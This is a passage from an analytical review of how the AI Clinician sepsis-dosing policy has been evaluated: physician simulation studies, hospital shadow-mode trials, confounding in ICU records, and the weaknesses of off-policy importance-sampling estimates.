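Much of what physicians recognised as dangerous, however, may have been a badly wrong vasopressor dose. Their final vasopressor doses differed on average by 0.04 µg/kg/min from the safe recommendations and by 0.30 µg/kg/min from the unsafe ones. For fluid, the average differences were 171 mL/h and 155 mL/h, so the unsafe fluid advice was no more unusual than the safe advice. These averages mix overdoses with underdoses, but they give little reason to expect doctors to notice a dangerous volume of fluid as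 quickly, since its harm takes longer to appear.

A physician who refuses a recommended dose can still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The change after unsafe advice was nearly as large as the hypothetical patient's entire dose in hours 4–8. In at least one of the cases, the shift seems to have come mainly from physicians who asked for senior help, which makes it less worrying if help arrives before the drug is given.

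### Where the physicians looked

Developers often hope that a doctor who reads the explanation for a bad recommendation will see that the reasons don't fit the patient and reject the dose. In the simulation, the screen showed four kinds of explanation around each recommendation, including the measurements that had most influenced it and the predicted change in mortality. Nagendran and colleagues recorded the physicians' gaze with eye-tracking glasses and used it as a sign of attention.

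Physicians' eyes rested on the computer's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have compared the dose with what they already understood about the patient.

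This result is weak evidence on whether good explanations could help. The researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose for each patient, so physicians could not have used them to tell which dose was dangerous. Physicians still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each kind of explanation did not match how much they had looked at it.

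### How many stops would hit a dangerous dose

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, far more than anyone would accept in a hospital. Suppose the true share were 5 per cent and physicians stopped advice at the same rates as before. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 would be unsafe and physicians would stop about 42 of them. They would also stop about 276 of the 950 safe ones. The probability that a stopped recommendation was unsafe is then

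$$\frac{0.05\times0.83}{0.05\times0.83+0.95\times0.29}\approx 0.13$$

About 13 per cent of the recommendations that clinicians stopped would be unsafe. This share depends heavily on how common unsafe recommendations are. The AI Clinician broke the four 2022 rules in about 2 per cent of decisions.

| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe share of stopped advice | Unsafe share of advice let through |
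|---|---|---|
| 33% (the simulation) | 59% | 11% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.5% |

When few of the policy's recommendations are unsafe, patients face little danger, because few unsafe ones can get past physicians and a doctor who stops a safe dose simply gives another. But the share of recommendations that physicians stop is then a poor measure of the policy's safety. Physicians would stop 29 per cent of recommendations if none were unsafe and about 32 per cent if 5 per cent were unsafe, and it would take thousands of judgements to tell these two rates apart.

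The rates would probably change in real use. After seeing many sensible recommendations, doctors may check the next one less carefully, or they may learn to stop fewer safe ones. In the simulation, the researchers told physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on current patients, which may have kept them alert.

### A better dose that looks like a mistake

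Other features of the simulation also made the task easier than real practice. The researchers invented all the advice, so no physician was judging the AI Clinician or any other learned policy. They deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme and acknowledge that this may have raised the share that physicians stopped. The unsafe cases included no borderline doses, which many doctors would be uncomfortable with but few would call dangerous. Each case required a single decision about the next hour, without time pressure, so physicians did not have to notice a dose that looks harmless at first but becomes an overdose hours later.

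Doctors also defined "unsafe". The researchers designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and specialists from Imperial's own critical care research group checked the cases beforehand and agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants came largely from the hospital trust linked to the same university. The 83 per cent therefore measures how often some intensive care doctors agree with others who may well have had the same training. This limitation matters little where known physiology supports the label, as with a large vasopressor dose at high blood pressure, but it matters more when a dose is merely unusual.

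The study describes the resulting problem as a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Developers build learned policies to improve on current practice, and a policy can do that only by sometimes recommending what doctors would not have done. Some of these departures may be discoveries and others errors, and the doctor has to tell them apart, often without being given a reason. For the hypothetical patient, the same recommendation of 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and no fluid could reflect a real pattern in thousands of stays or the chance survival of six patients, as happened with the surgical patient in the study by Ji and colleagues.

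The dilemma is less severe if a policy's benefit comes from choosing well among doses that doctors already consider safe, because doctors would then stop the dangerous recommendations and accept the useful ones. But the physicians also stopped 29 per cent of the advice that the researchers considered safe, and that could easily include useful recommendations.

For future studies, the authors suggest defining unsafe decisions by the opinions of an expert panel or by whether the user could be legally liable for them. Both definitions would count against a new and better dose, since panels and courts tend to judge doctors by accepted practice. A more demanding test would be to ask the doctor what harm the dose would do and how soon. A colleague can check a prediction such as "Her pressure is already 100 and this will raise it further", but "nobody gives that much" offers no prediction to check.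 The authors also suggest that systems should report the uncertainty of their recommendations. A doctor who knew that a dose was based on data from six patients would have good reason to refuse it.

Some researchers treat resemblance to doctors' decisions as itself a sign of safety. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test" of a system for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Clinicians will try to tell the system's recommendations from the treatment doctors gave. Such a test could expose bizarre advice, but a system could also fail it by recommending better treatment than doctors usually give.

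### The AI Clinician in hospitals

Two studies could use the real system's advice instead of invented advice. In the first, XP1, the AI Clinician processes the records of current intensive care patients at two London hospital trusts in "shadow mode", so the doctors treating those patients do not see its recommendations. A research ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The evaluators are off-duty senior doctors, who read the data in batches without patients' names.

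According to the registry entry for Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, each evaluator gives a rate of fluid and of vasopressor before seeing the computer's dose and again afterwards. They then choose one of five labels for the computer's dose, from "certainly too low" through "likely appropriate" to "certainly too high". The investigators plan to report the typical gap between the two sets of doses and the share of recommendations under each label.

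Having evaluators record their own dose before they see the recommendation avoids some of its influence on their judgement. But the labels measure whether a dose is appropriate, which is closer to the disputed question of which dose is best than to whether a dose is dangerous. An evaluator could call 75 mL over four hours "certainly too low" for a patient it would not harm. The study also aims to recruit only 15 participants.

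XP2 moves the system to bedside computers in four intensive care units, where it will run in real time. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, doctors will say whether the recommended dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The last question is almost the same as the one in the simulation, so the answers could show how often doctors would stop real recommendations, but not how many dangerous ones they caught, because nobody will have labelled the advice as safe or unsafe beforehand. The planned data also do not include a dose the doctor chose before seeing the computer's.

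Both studies exclude patients for whom full active treatment is not planned, which removes one common reason for leaving low blood pressure untreated. Neither is designed to determine whether the system's doses help patients. Imperial presents XP2 as a feasibility test before a large randomised trial.

Neither registry entry contains results. The XP2 entry describes XP1 in the past tense, as a study that let the investigators check the algorithm's safety in current British patients. But in the first half of 2026, the registry still listed XP1 as enrolling and XP2 as not yet enrolling.

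## Confounding in patient records and in clinical experience

Clinicians who grade a dose have to predict what it will do. Hospital records contain what happened to tens of thousands of patients after real doses, which seems a firmer basis for a grade. But the doctors in those records chose each dose for a reason, and the reason often affected the patient's survival as well. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, define a confounder as any information that influenced a treatment decision and also had an effect on its outcome. Because of such a factor, the death rate among treated patients differs from the rate that would follow if doctors treated everyone:

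$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{treated})\neq P(\text{death if everyone were treated})$$

### A helpful treatment that looks deadly

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with mild sepsis and 1,000 with severe sepsis, and its doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
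| Severe | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,100 | 376 (34%) | 900 | 130 (14%) |

The treatment lowers mortality in both groups, yet treated patients as a whole die more than twice as often as untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were severely ill and most of the untreated ones were not. A researcher can correct for this by calculating mortality within each group and then averaging the two groups by size. Mortality would be 24 per cent if doctors treated everyone (the average of 8 and 40) and 30 per cent if they treated nobody (the average of 10 and 50).

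This correction works only if the records measure severity well. Suppose they label a fifth of the mild patients as severe and a fifth of the severe patients as mild. Among patients recorded as mild, mortality is then 25 per cent with treatment and 11 per cent without. Among those recorded as severe, it is 38 per cent with treatment and 23 per cent without. The treatment looks harmful in both groups, even after the researcher adjusts for recorded severity.

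Something similar seems to happen with real data. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation in intensive care databases from Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg. After they adjusted for age, sex, organ failure and vital signs, ventilation still appeared to increase deaths among the patients who had received it. They call this finding a near-certain sign of hidden confounding and write that experts would strongly reject it, because doctors usually have a good reason to ventilate a patient.

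They then looked for the missing factors in the clinical notes of the Boston patients. A program compared 2,000 pairs of patients. Both patients in each pair had seemed about equally likely to need ventilation, but only one received it. Of the 20 conditions that most often distinguished the ventilated patient, 17 were plausible reasons to ventilate, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. But adjusting for these conditions did not significantly change the estimate. Plečko and colleagues suspect that clinicians record even highly relevant conditions in the notes for only a minority of the patients who have them.

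### How one dose affects the next

The hypothetical 58-year-old received 2,100 mL of fluid in her first four hours. The fluid affected her blood pressure at hour 4, and her doctors chose the norepinephrine dose partly based on that pressure. To estimate the norepinephrine's effect, a researcher should compare her with patients who had the same pressure at hour 4. But this comparison leaves out part of the fluid's effect, since fluid can help by raising blood pressure. A researcher therefore can't correctly estimate the effects of both treatments with a single adjustment.

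Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by taking one interval at a time. It compares actions among patients in the same state and counts the later change of state as a result of the action. This works only if every state includes everything that influenced both the next dose and the patient's prospects, an assumption called sequential ignorability. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that researchers often leave this assumption unstated, and that it almost never holds when nobody knows the rule behind the original decisions.

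Namkoong and colleagues also show that a little hidden confounding at each decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose an unrecorded factor makes each of a patient's 18 doses 10 per cent more likely than the recorded state implies. The whole sequence is then about 5.6 times (1.1^18) as likely as it seems. The bias is easier to limit if the hidden factor affects only one decision. They give the example of antibiotics on arrival at hospital, and assume that the team follows standard protocols afterwards. That assumption is harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors, because doctors keep adjusting them to what they see at the bedside.

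Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tried to detect confounding in the standard sepsis data. They weighted the patients to make groups that received different treatments similar in their measurements, then checked whether this had worked. In patients held back for testing, the weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two four-hour intervals, or the first four when they considered fluids alone. Later, so few patients shared any one sequence of doses that the check became uninformative. Two common methods of stabilising the weights made the groups look more balanced than they were.

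Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check cannot assess such long sequences. Either way, nobody can call those studies statistically robust. Even if the studies had passed the check, their estimates might not be valid, because passing is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

### What the doctor knew and the record lacks

A review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), still treats this as the core problem of learning from intensive care data: the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. Some of these reasons are major facts about the patient. In the two cases that Ji and colleagues inspected, the model's data left out one patient's recent heart surgery and the other's lung tumour. Namkoong and colleagues mention reasons that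 are harder to record, including undiagnosed illnesses and what doctors notice by looking at patients or talking with them.

Ji and colleagues also report that the AI Clinician's developers tried to remove patients on comfort care by excluding those who had received a vasopressor, were off it when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule did not exclude the man with the tumour, whose comfort care began well after his trajectory ended. Nor would it exclude a patient who declined vasopressors from the start. It may also make stopping a vasopressor look safer than it was, since it removes some patients who died soon after coming off the drug but keeps those who lived.

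Information can also get lost after a hospital has recorded it. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, using the same kind of clustering as the AI Clinician, and learned a policy from them. They repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

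### Vasopressors in the last hours of life

Missing information matters most when a patient is near death. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained policies that choose a treatment every hour and compared them with what doctors had done for patients who died. The policies recommended a vasopressor more often as death approached. Doctors had given one only about 40 per cent of the time on average, and this share dropped rapidly in the last ten hours. Several training methods gave similar results, so the pattern does not come from one algorithm.

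Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that such patients could benefit from more frequent vasopressors, but they caution that the difference does not mean doctors were acting badly. Families often decide, after talking with the physician, to stop life-prolonging treatment, and the training data did not include these decisions.

The missing decisions may also have distorted what the policies learned. After a family stops treatment, the record shows a patient who received no vasopressor and died within hours. A model trained on many such cases may estimate that withholding the drug is deadly, even if the drug could not have saved any of them. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the paper's finding that, for patients who later died, the model gave "no treatment" a higher risk of death than any other action.

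Confounding can also push a policy in the opposite direction. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The algorithm therefore selected options that doctors had rarely or never tried, because those options had few deaths on record.

### Agreement with the treating doctor

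A policy's rate of agreement with treating doctors is an unreliable measure of its quality, even though doctors know things that the records leave out. The policy can match a decision without having the doctor's reason for it. Suppose a doctor stops norepinephrine because the family has chosen comfort care, and the policy also recommends none. This counts as agreement, yet the policy would make the same recommendation for a patient with identical measurements whose family wants full treatment. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the policy may lack information or the doctor may be wrong.

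An agreement rate also depends heavily on easy decisions. In the records the developers used to test the AI Clinician, patients were on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time. A policy that never gave them would therefore agree with doctors 83 per cent of the time about whether to give them, and all of its disagreements would involve patients whose doctors thought they needed vasopressors.

Researchers still report agreement with doctors as a merit. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared a new training method with an older one on the Boston sepsis records. The new policy agreed with doctors on 64 per cent of decisions and the older one on 69 per cent. Wanjari does not count this against the new policy because, in his account, the older method had collapsed into copying doctors. Yet he presents the new policy's higher agreement in the last few steps of each stay as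 an advantage (86 per cent against 75 per cent).

Wanjari argues that the last doses before discharge probably stabilised the patient, and that the last doses before death were the doctor's response to a crisis. However, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that doctors gave fewer and fewer vasopressors in the hours before a patient died. A policy could score well in those hours by copying the withdrawal of treatment, because it gets credit for matching the doctor whether the patient lived or died.

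### Why bad policies produce the same U

Another common evaluation compares patient outcomes at different levels of disagreement between doctor and policy. For each patient, researchers subtract the recommended dose from the dose the doctor gave, then plot mortality against this gap. If the curve forms a U with its lowest point at zero, patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy died least often. The AI Clinician's developers published such curves. The 2020 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took the lower mortality they showed to suggest that computer-based dosing exceeds clinicians' lifetime experience "by many-fold". In 2022, *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* cited the same pattern as consistent with its own results.

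Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that the inference fails. They plotted the curve for a policy learned from Boston patients, a policy that chose doses at random, and a policy that never treated anyone. The learned policy produced the expected U, but so did the other two, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored this paper, which appeared in May 2018, six months before their own article.

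For the policy of never treating, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the curve rises because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The other policies give similar curves because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Most doses in the records are small and a few are very large, so all the levels except the highest are close to zero on the scale of the plot. If a patient received 2,100 mL and four policies recommended 0, 30, 120 and 400 mL, the gaps would be 2,100, 2,070, 1,980 and 1,700 mL. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, the gap mostly measures how much fluid the doctor gave.

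In the original AI Clinician curves, gaps in opposite directions also cancelled out, as Komorowski and colleagues conceded in 2019. For a litre too much and then a litre too little, the average gap is zero, but the sum of the absolute gaps is two litres:

$$\frac{(+1000)+(-1000)}{2}=0\ \text{mL},\qquad |{+1000}|+|{-1000}|=2000\ \text{mL}$$

The developers redrew the curves using the second kind of sum, for 3,417 Boston patients and 80,257 from the other database, and wrote that this gave "a different picture". But severity still confounds the new curves, because sicker patients receive larger doses and a total also grows with the number of intervals a patient spends in intensive care.

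Researchers still use a more careful version of the method. Tan and colleagues, in a 2026 study of policies trained on discharge summaries, measured the average distance between the given and recommended dose levels, regardless of direction. They adjusted for age, chronic illness and several measures of severity at baseline. For their new policy, each one-standard-deviation increase in this distance was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death. A random policy produced only weak or inconsistent associations, so this version seems to pass the test that the 2018 curves failed.

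The test is easier to pass than it looks, though. On a scale of five levels, patients who received none of a drug and patients who received the most are both, on average, two levels away from a random recommendation. Distance from the random policy therefore hardly distinguishes small doses from large ones, and the association could be weak even if large doses were only a sign of severe illness. A policy of never treating would be a harder test, but Tan and colleagues did not include one. Patients whose treatment was far from the new policy had also received much more fluid and vasopressor, as expected if the distance partly measured how ill they were. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but doctors there presumably give more treatment to sicker patients too. Tan and colleagues call their results associations and do not claim that the policy is optimal.

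### Doctors learn from the same patients

If severity confounds the patient records, it may confound doctors' sense of which doses work in the same way. This argument is a reconstruction, and only some of its steps have a source. Gottesman and colleagues state that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often. Namkoong and colleagues write that clinicians tend to extrapolate too far from past experience and are slow to correct mistakes. The argument also assumes that doctors judge a dose partly by how their own patients fared after it, which is plausible.

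A doctor who had seen all 2,000 patients in the example, and remembered only who was treated and who died, would believe that the treatment more than doubled the risk of death. Real doctors also remember how ill their patients were, but that may not be enough. Only a tenth of the severe patients went untreated, so a doctor with 50 severe patients would see about five without the treatment. Two or three of those five would die, compared with 18 of the 45 treated patients, and the doctor could not recognise a benefit from those numbers.

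Experience can also make a treatment look better than it is. Doctors tend to give fluid when blood pressure is at its lowest, and in some patients the pressure would have risen anyway. A doctor who sees the pressure recover after a bolus may credit the fluid even in those patients.

Gottesman and colleagues warn against dismissing hospital records altogether, which they compare to telling a clinician to ignore colleagues and learn only from personal experience. The objection to records also applies to that personal experience. If the pooled experience of thousands of doctors misleads because treatment depended on how sick patients were, one doctor's experience can mislead for the same reason, and it covers far fewer patients.

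### What clinicians know besides outcomes

Clinicians can reply that they learn from more than which patients lived or died. This reply is also a reconstruction, although both sides of the 2019 exchange used parts of it. Jeter and colleagues appealed to physiology when they stressed how quickly vasopressors act. If a patient's blood pressure rises within minutes of starting norepinephrine and falls when a nurse stops it, the doctor is comparing the same patient on and off the drug, so differences in severity between patients hardly matter. This comparison gives good evidence about blood pressure in the next hour, but much weaker evidence about survival at 90 days.

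Komorowski and colleagues appealed to trials, which assign treatments at random so that the severity of a patient's illness does not affect which treatment the patient gets. A doctor who knows the trials does not have to rely on personal experience. But the large trials found no clear difference in deaths between the main strategies that doctors dispute, so on those questions doctors must still use other knowledge, including their own confounded experience.

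Doctors also see the patient. Plečko and colleagues point out that a hidden factor can influence a treatment only if the person choosing it has access to that factor. The treating doctor therefore has information that a computer lacks, and can use it to spot a recommendation that does not suit the patient. The argument that this information also protects the doctor's general beliefs about doses from confounding goes further, and is again a reconstruction. Plečko and colleagues warn that doctors may act on cues they cannot put into words. Even a doctor who knows exactly why a patient got more fluid does not know how that patient would have fared with less. Experts who read the chart months later lack most of the bedside information, although they still know the physiology and the trials.

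The ventilation study shows how much depends on these other sources. Its argument for hidden confounding relies on experts rejecting the idea that ventilation harms the patients who get it. If experts knew about ventilation only from watching ventilated patients, many of whom die, they would have no independent reason to reject that idea. They can reject it because they understand what happens to a patient who cannot breathe. Similar knowledge can rule out accepting very low blood pressure, but it helps much less in choosing between 100 and 400 mL for the hypothetical patient in hours 4–8.

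### Two million hours, with and without the doses

Anyone's ability to learn the right dose from outcomes also depends on how much the recorded doses affected what happened next. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this with about two million hours of data from 33,779 patients with sepsis. They trained 81 models to predict how a patient's condition would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours, as measured by three common severity scores. Some models learned from the patient's measurements and the fluid and vasopressor doses that followed, some from the measurements alone, and some from the doses alone.

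Giving the models the doses did not significantly improve their predictions. The researchers also gave the trained models false doses, either zero for everyone or real doses shuffled at random, and the typical error changed by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The error rose more clearly only when the false input was the average dose for every patient at every hour, which is a very unusual pattern of treatment.

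One possible explanation is that doctors treat similar patients so consistently that the dose can be predicted from the measurements. To check this, Park and colleagues trained other models to make this prediction. The models predicted the doses poorly, especially for fluids, so similar patients did seem to receive different doses. Park and colleagues conclude that the doses vary, but not enough to cause measurable differences in outcome in these data. Unrecorded features of the patients, or chance, may matter more. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have failed to make good use of the doses, and that filling in missing measurements may have made patients look more alike than they were.

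If Park and colleagues are right, a learned policy has very little evidence for ranking the 25 dose combinations in each state. The same point applies to clinicians, although Park and colleagues do not make this argument. A doctor who has treated a few hundred patients is unlikely to have learned from their outcomes alone what a computer could not detect in 33,779 patients.

The result does not prove that doses make no difference, because confounding can hide a benefit as well as reverse it. If doctors give more fluid to patients who are getting worse in ways the record misses, and the fluid helps, the two effects may cancel out and make the dose seem irrelevant. Park and colleagues suggest studying emergency departments, which specialise less in sepsis than intensive care units do, or studying only the most important decisions. More varied treatment would give a computer more to learn from,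 but only if the variation did not depend on unrecorded differences between patients.

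## Estimating a policy's value from past patients

The AI Clinician's developers had no patients whose doses the system had chosen, so they used the records of patients treated by doctors to estimate how many would have lived under the system's recommendations. This method is called off-policy evaluation, and the claim that the system would save lives depends on it.

A researcher can run the learned policy through a model of how patients respond, such as the AI Clinician's transition table, and count the simulated deaths. This tends to make the policy look better than it is, because the policy was optimized on the same table, including its errors. Importance sampling instead uses the real outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. The AI Clinician's developers used a version of this method.

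### Three invented patients

The researcher starts with patients the computer did not learn from and estimates how often doctors gave each dose in each state. Every patient $i$ then gets a weight:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_L(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_C(s_t,a_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state in interval $t$, $a_t$ is the dose the doctor gave, and $T_i$ is the number of intervals. The learned policy chooses that dose with probability $\pi_L$, and doctors choose it with probability $\pi_C$. If the learned policy picks a single dose for each state, $\pi_L$ is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch reduces the patient's whole weight to zero. Dividing by $\pi_C$ compensates for the patients lost. If only one doctor in ten gives the recommended dose, the patient who received it also represents nine similar patients who did not.

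The plain estimate multiplies each patient's reward $R_i$ by the weight and divides the total by the number of patients $N$. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_iR_i,\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose three patients each have two intervals, with the AI Clinician's rewards and no discount.

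| Patient | Chance that doctors give these two doses | Doses match the learned policy | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Both | 10 | +100 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Both | 2.5 | −100 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | First only | 0 | +100 |

$$\hat V_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1000-250+0}{3}=250,\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{1000-250+0}{12.5}=60$$

The plain estimate is impossible, since no policy can score above 100. The plain method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single repetition can be wildly wrong. The weighted estimate stays within the range of the rewards, but it has some bias in small samples. For example, if B had not matched either, the weighted estimate would be 100 simply because A survived. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted form for the AI Clinician. In their 2019 reply, they acknowledged that the estimate and its confidence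 intervals may be biased, but they preferred this form because the bias shrinks as the data grow.

The doctors' own value in this example is the ordinary average of the three rewards, about 33. The learned policy therefore appears to be 27 points better, but almost all of the evidence is patient A. The effective sample size measures this dependence:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{12.5^2}{10^2+2.5^2}\approx 1.5$$

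Had A died, the policy's estimated value would have been minus 100.

### What the records must contain

The weights correct for differences between patients only if there is no unmeasured confounding, an assumption that sepsis records probably violate.

The two policies must also overlap, meaning that in every state doctors must sometimes have given the dose the learned policy recommends. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, doctors left 80 per cent of the mild cases and 10 per cent of the severe ones untreated. To estimate mortality if nobody were treated, importance sampling gives each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25 and each untreated severe patient a weight of 10. The 100 untreated severe patients then represent all 1,000 severe patients, and the estimate is 30 per cent, which is correct. If doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no untreated severe patients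 to represent the group.

Finally, the researcher has to estimate the clinician policy correctly. If doctors actually give patient A's second dose 40 per cent of the time, not 20, A's weight falls from 10 to 5. The weighted estimate then falls from 60 to 33, the same as the doctors' own value, so the new policy's apparent advantage came entirely from an error in one probability.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a model to predict doctors' doses in the Boston sepsis records and found that such errors were largest among the doses to which it gave a low probability. Those doses also produce the largest weights, so errors there distort the estimate most. The AI Clinician's developers had recommended calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. When Luo and colleagues tried a common form of it, more of the probabilities moved close to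 0 or 1, and the largest weights became even larger.

### Thirteen matches in a row

Even if all three assumptions hold, long sequences leave very few patients to learn from. Suppose a doctor and a learned policy choose the same dose 70 per cent of the time, and a patient's stay has 13 intervals. If each agreement is independent of the others, the share of patients whose treatment matches throughout is

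$$0.7^{13}\approx 0.0097$$

or about 1 per cent. In reality agreement is not independent, because a stable patient may match for hours on end, but the problem remains. In most of the AI Clinician's states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had taken the recommended action. That is some reassurance about a single decision. Over a whole stay it is very little, since even 30 per cent agreement at each of 13 steps would leave fewer than two matching patients in ten million.

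Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches for a learned policy with 750 states, as in the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals (about 15 hours) compared with 13 for all patients, which left fewer decisions where the doctor's treatment could differ from the policy's.

The researchers also tried a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to ordinary practice as a policy with one dose per state can be. It matched 167 patients, or 4 per cent, with an average stay of six intervals. Most patients dropped out even here because doctors' decisions vary so much, and that variation is also what makes a learned policy attractive.

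A death rate estimated from 25 patients is very imprecise. If five of them died and all had equal weight, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 41 per cent. On the scale from minus 100 to plus 100, that corresponds to a value between 19 and 86. This range includes both of the developers' estimates, 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for doctors. Their second database was about 20 times larger than this test set, so more patients may have matched, but a larger database does not make the matching patients more typical.

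The one-hour blocks that Jeter and colleagues preferred would leave even fewer patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout. If the doctor's treatment has a 90 per cent chance of matching the policy at each step, 15 per cent of patients match throughout 18 four-hour blocks, but only 0.05 per cent match throughout the 72 one-hour blocks that cover the same three days. Agreement might be higher in shorter blocks, but it would have to be about 97 per cent to keep 15 per cent of patients.

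Several methods reduce how much the estimate varies. Some weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, which helps little when the only reward follows the last decision. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction of the outcome and use the weights to correct the model's errors. Gottesman and colleagues tested four such methods on 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A weighted doubly robust method gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy, but its estimate retained some of its model's upward bias. The advantage disappeared under a weighted method that used no model.

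They recommend policies that stay close to clinical practice and offer several doses with different probabilities, so that more patients keep a weight above zero. This would make the estimate more reliable, though it limits how far a policy can depart from what doctors already do.

### What the values imply about deaths

Values on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100 are easy to misread. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate conversion, in which $m$ is the death rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $T$ the average number of intervals:

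$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\,\bigl[100(1-m)-100m\bigr]=100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With their discount of 0.95 and 13 intervals, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.51. At the actual mortality of 21 per cent, the doctors' policy has a value of 30. If nobody died, the value would be 51, so a model-based estimate of 50 implies practically no deaths. A value of 70 would require no deaths and an average stay of only about seven intervals. No choice of fluid and vasopressor doses could achieve this in patients with sepsis, some of whom have untreatable cancer.

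The AI Clinician used a milder discount of 0.99, so its values need a separate conversion.

| Estimated value | Deaths implied with discount 0.95, 13 intervals | With discount 0.99, 14 intervals | With no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 33% | 35% |
| 50 | 1% | 21% | 25% |
| 56.9 (doctors, in the 2018 article) | Impossible | 17% | 22% |
| 84.5 (AI Clinician, in the 2018 article) | Impossible | 1% | 8% |

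Stays in the Boston records averaged about 14 intervals. If stays in the second database were about as long, the 2018 estimates imply that the AI Clinician would cut mortality from about 17 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the discount is ignored, the fall would be from 22 to 8 per cent. None of the four large trials described earlier found a difference of more than three percentage points. A benefit this large is a reason to suspect the estimate, although a policy that adapts doses to each patient might do better than any strategy in those trials.

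### The policy that never treats

For their 2018 article, the developers built 500 versions of the model, each with its own states and transition table. For each version, they estimated the value of the learned policy, the doctors' treatment, random doses and a zero-drug policy, which never gave fluids or vasopressors. The zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most versions.

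Jeter and colleagues thought this absurd and concluded that something was wrong with the model or the measure. They also argued that the fault inflated the AI Clinician's score. Some patients die despite the best possible care, and their deaths lower the doctors' score. If the learned policy recommends different doses for these patients, their weights fall almost to zero and their deaths barely lower the policy's score. The policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with the doctors in hard cases and agreeing with them that stable patients need no drugs.

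Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate discards every patient who received either drug, so it evaluates only the healthiest patients. They argued that a policy benefiting from the same bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They added that the doctors' treatment resembles the zero-drug policy more than the AI Clinician does, yet had the lowest value of the three.

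Their explanation of the zero-drug result is correct. Suppose doctors in the hospital with 2,000 patients treat every severe case. About 25 per cent of all patients then die. If doctors treated nobody, 30 per cent would die, but the only untreated patients in the records are mild cases, of whom 10 per cent died. The weighted estimate for the zero-drug policy is therefore 10 per cent, and withholding treatment appears to save lives. Gottesman and colleagues had already found this pattern and explained it the same way.

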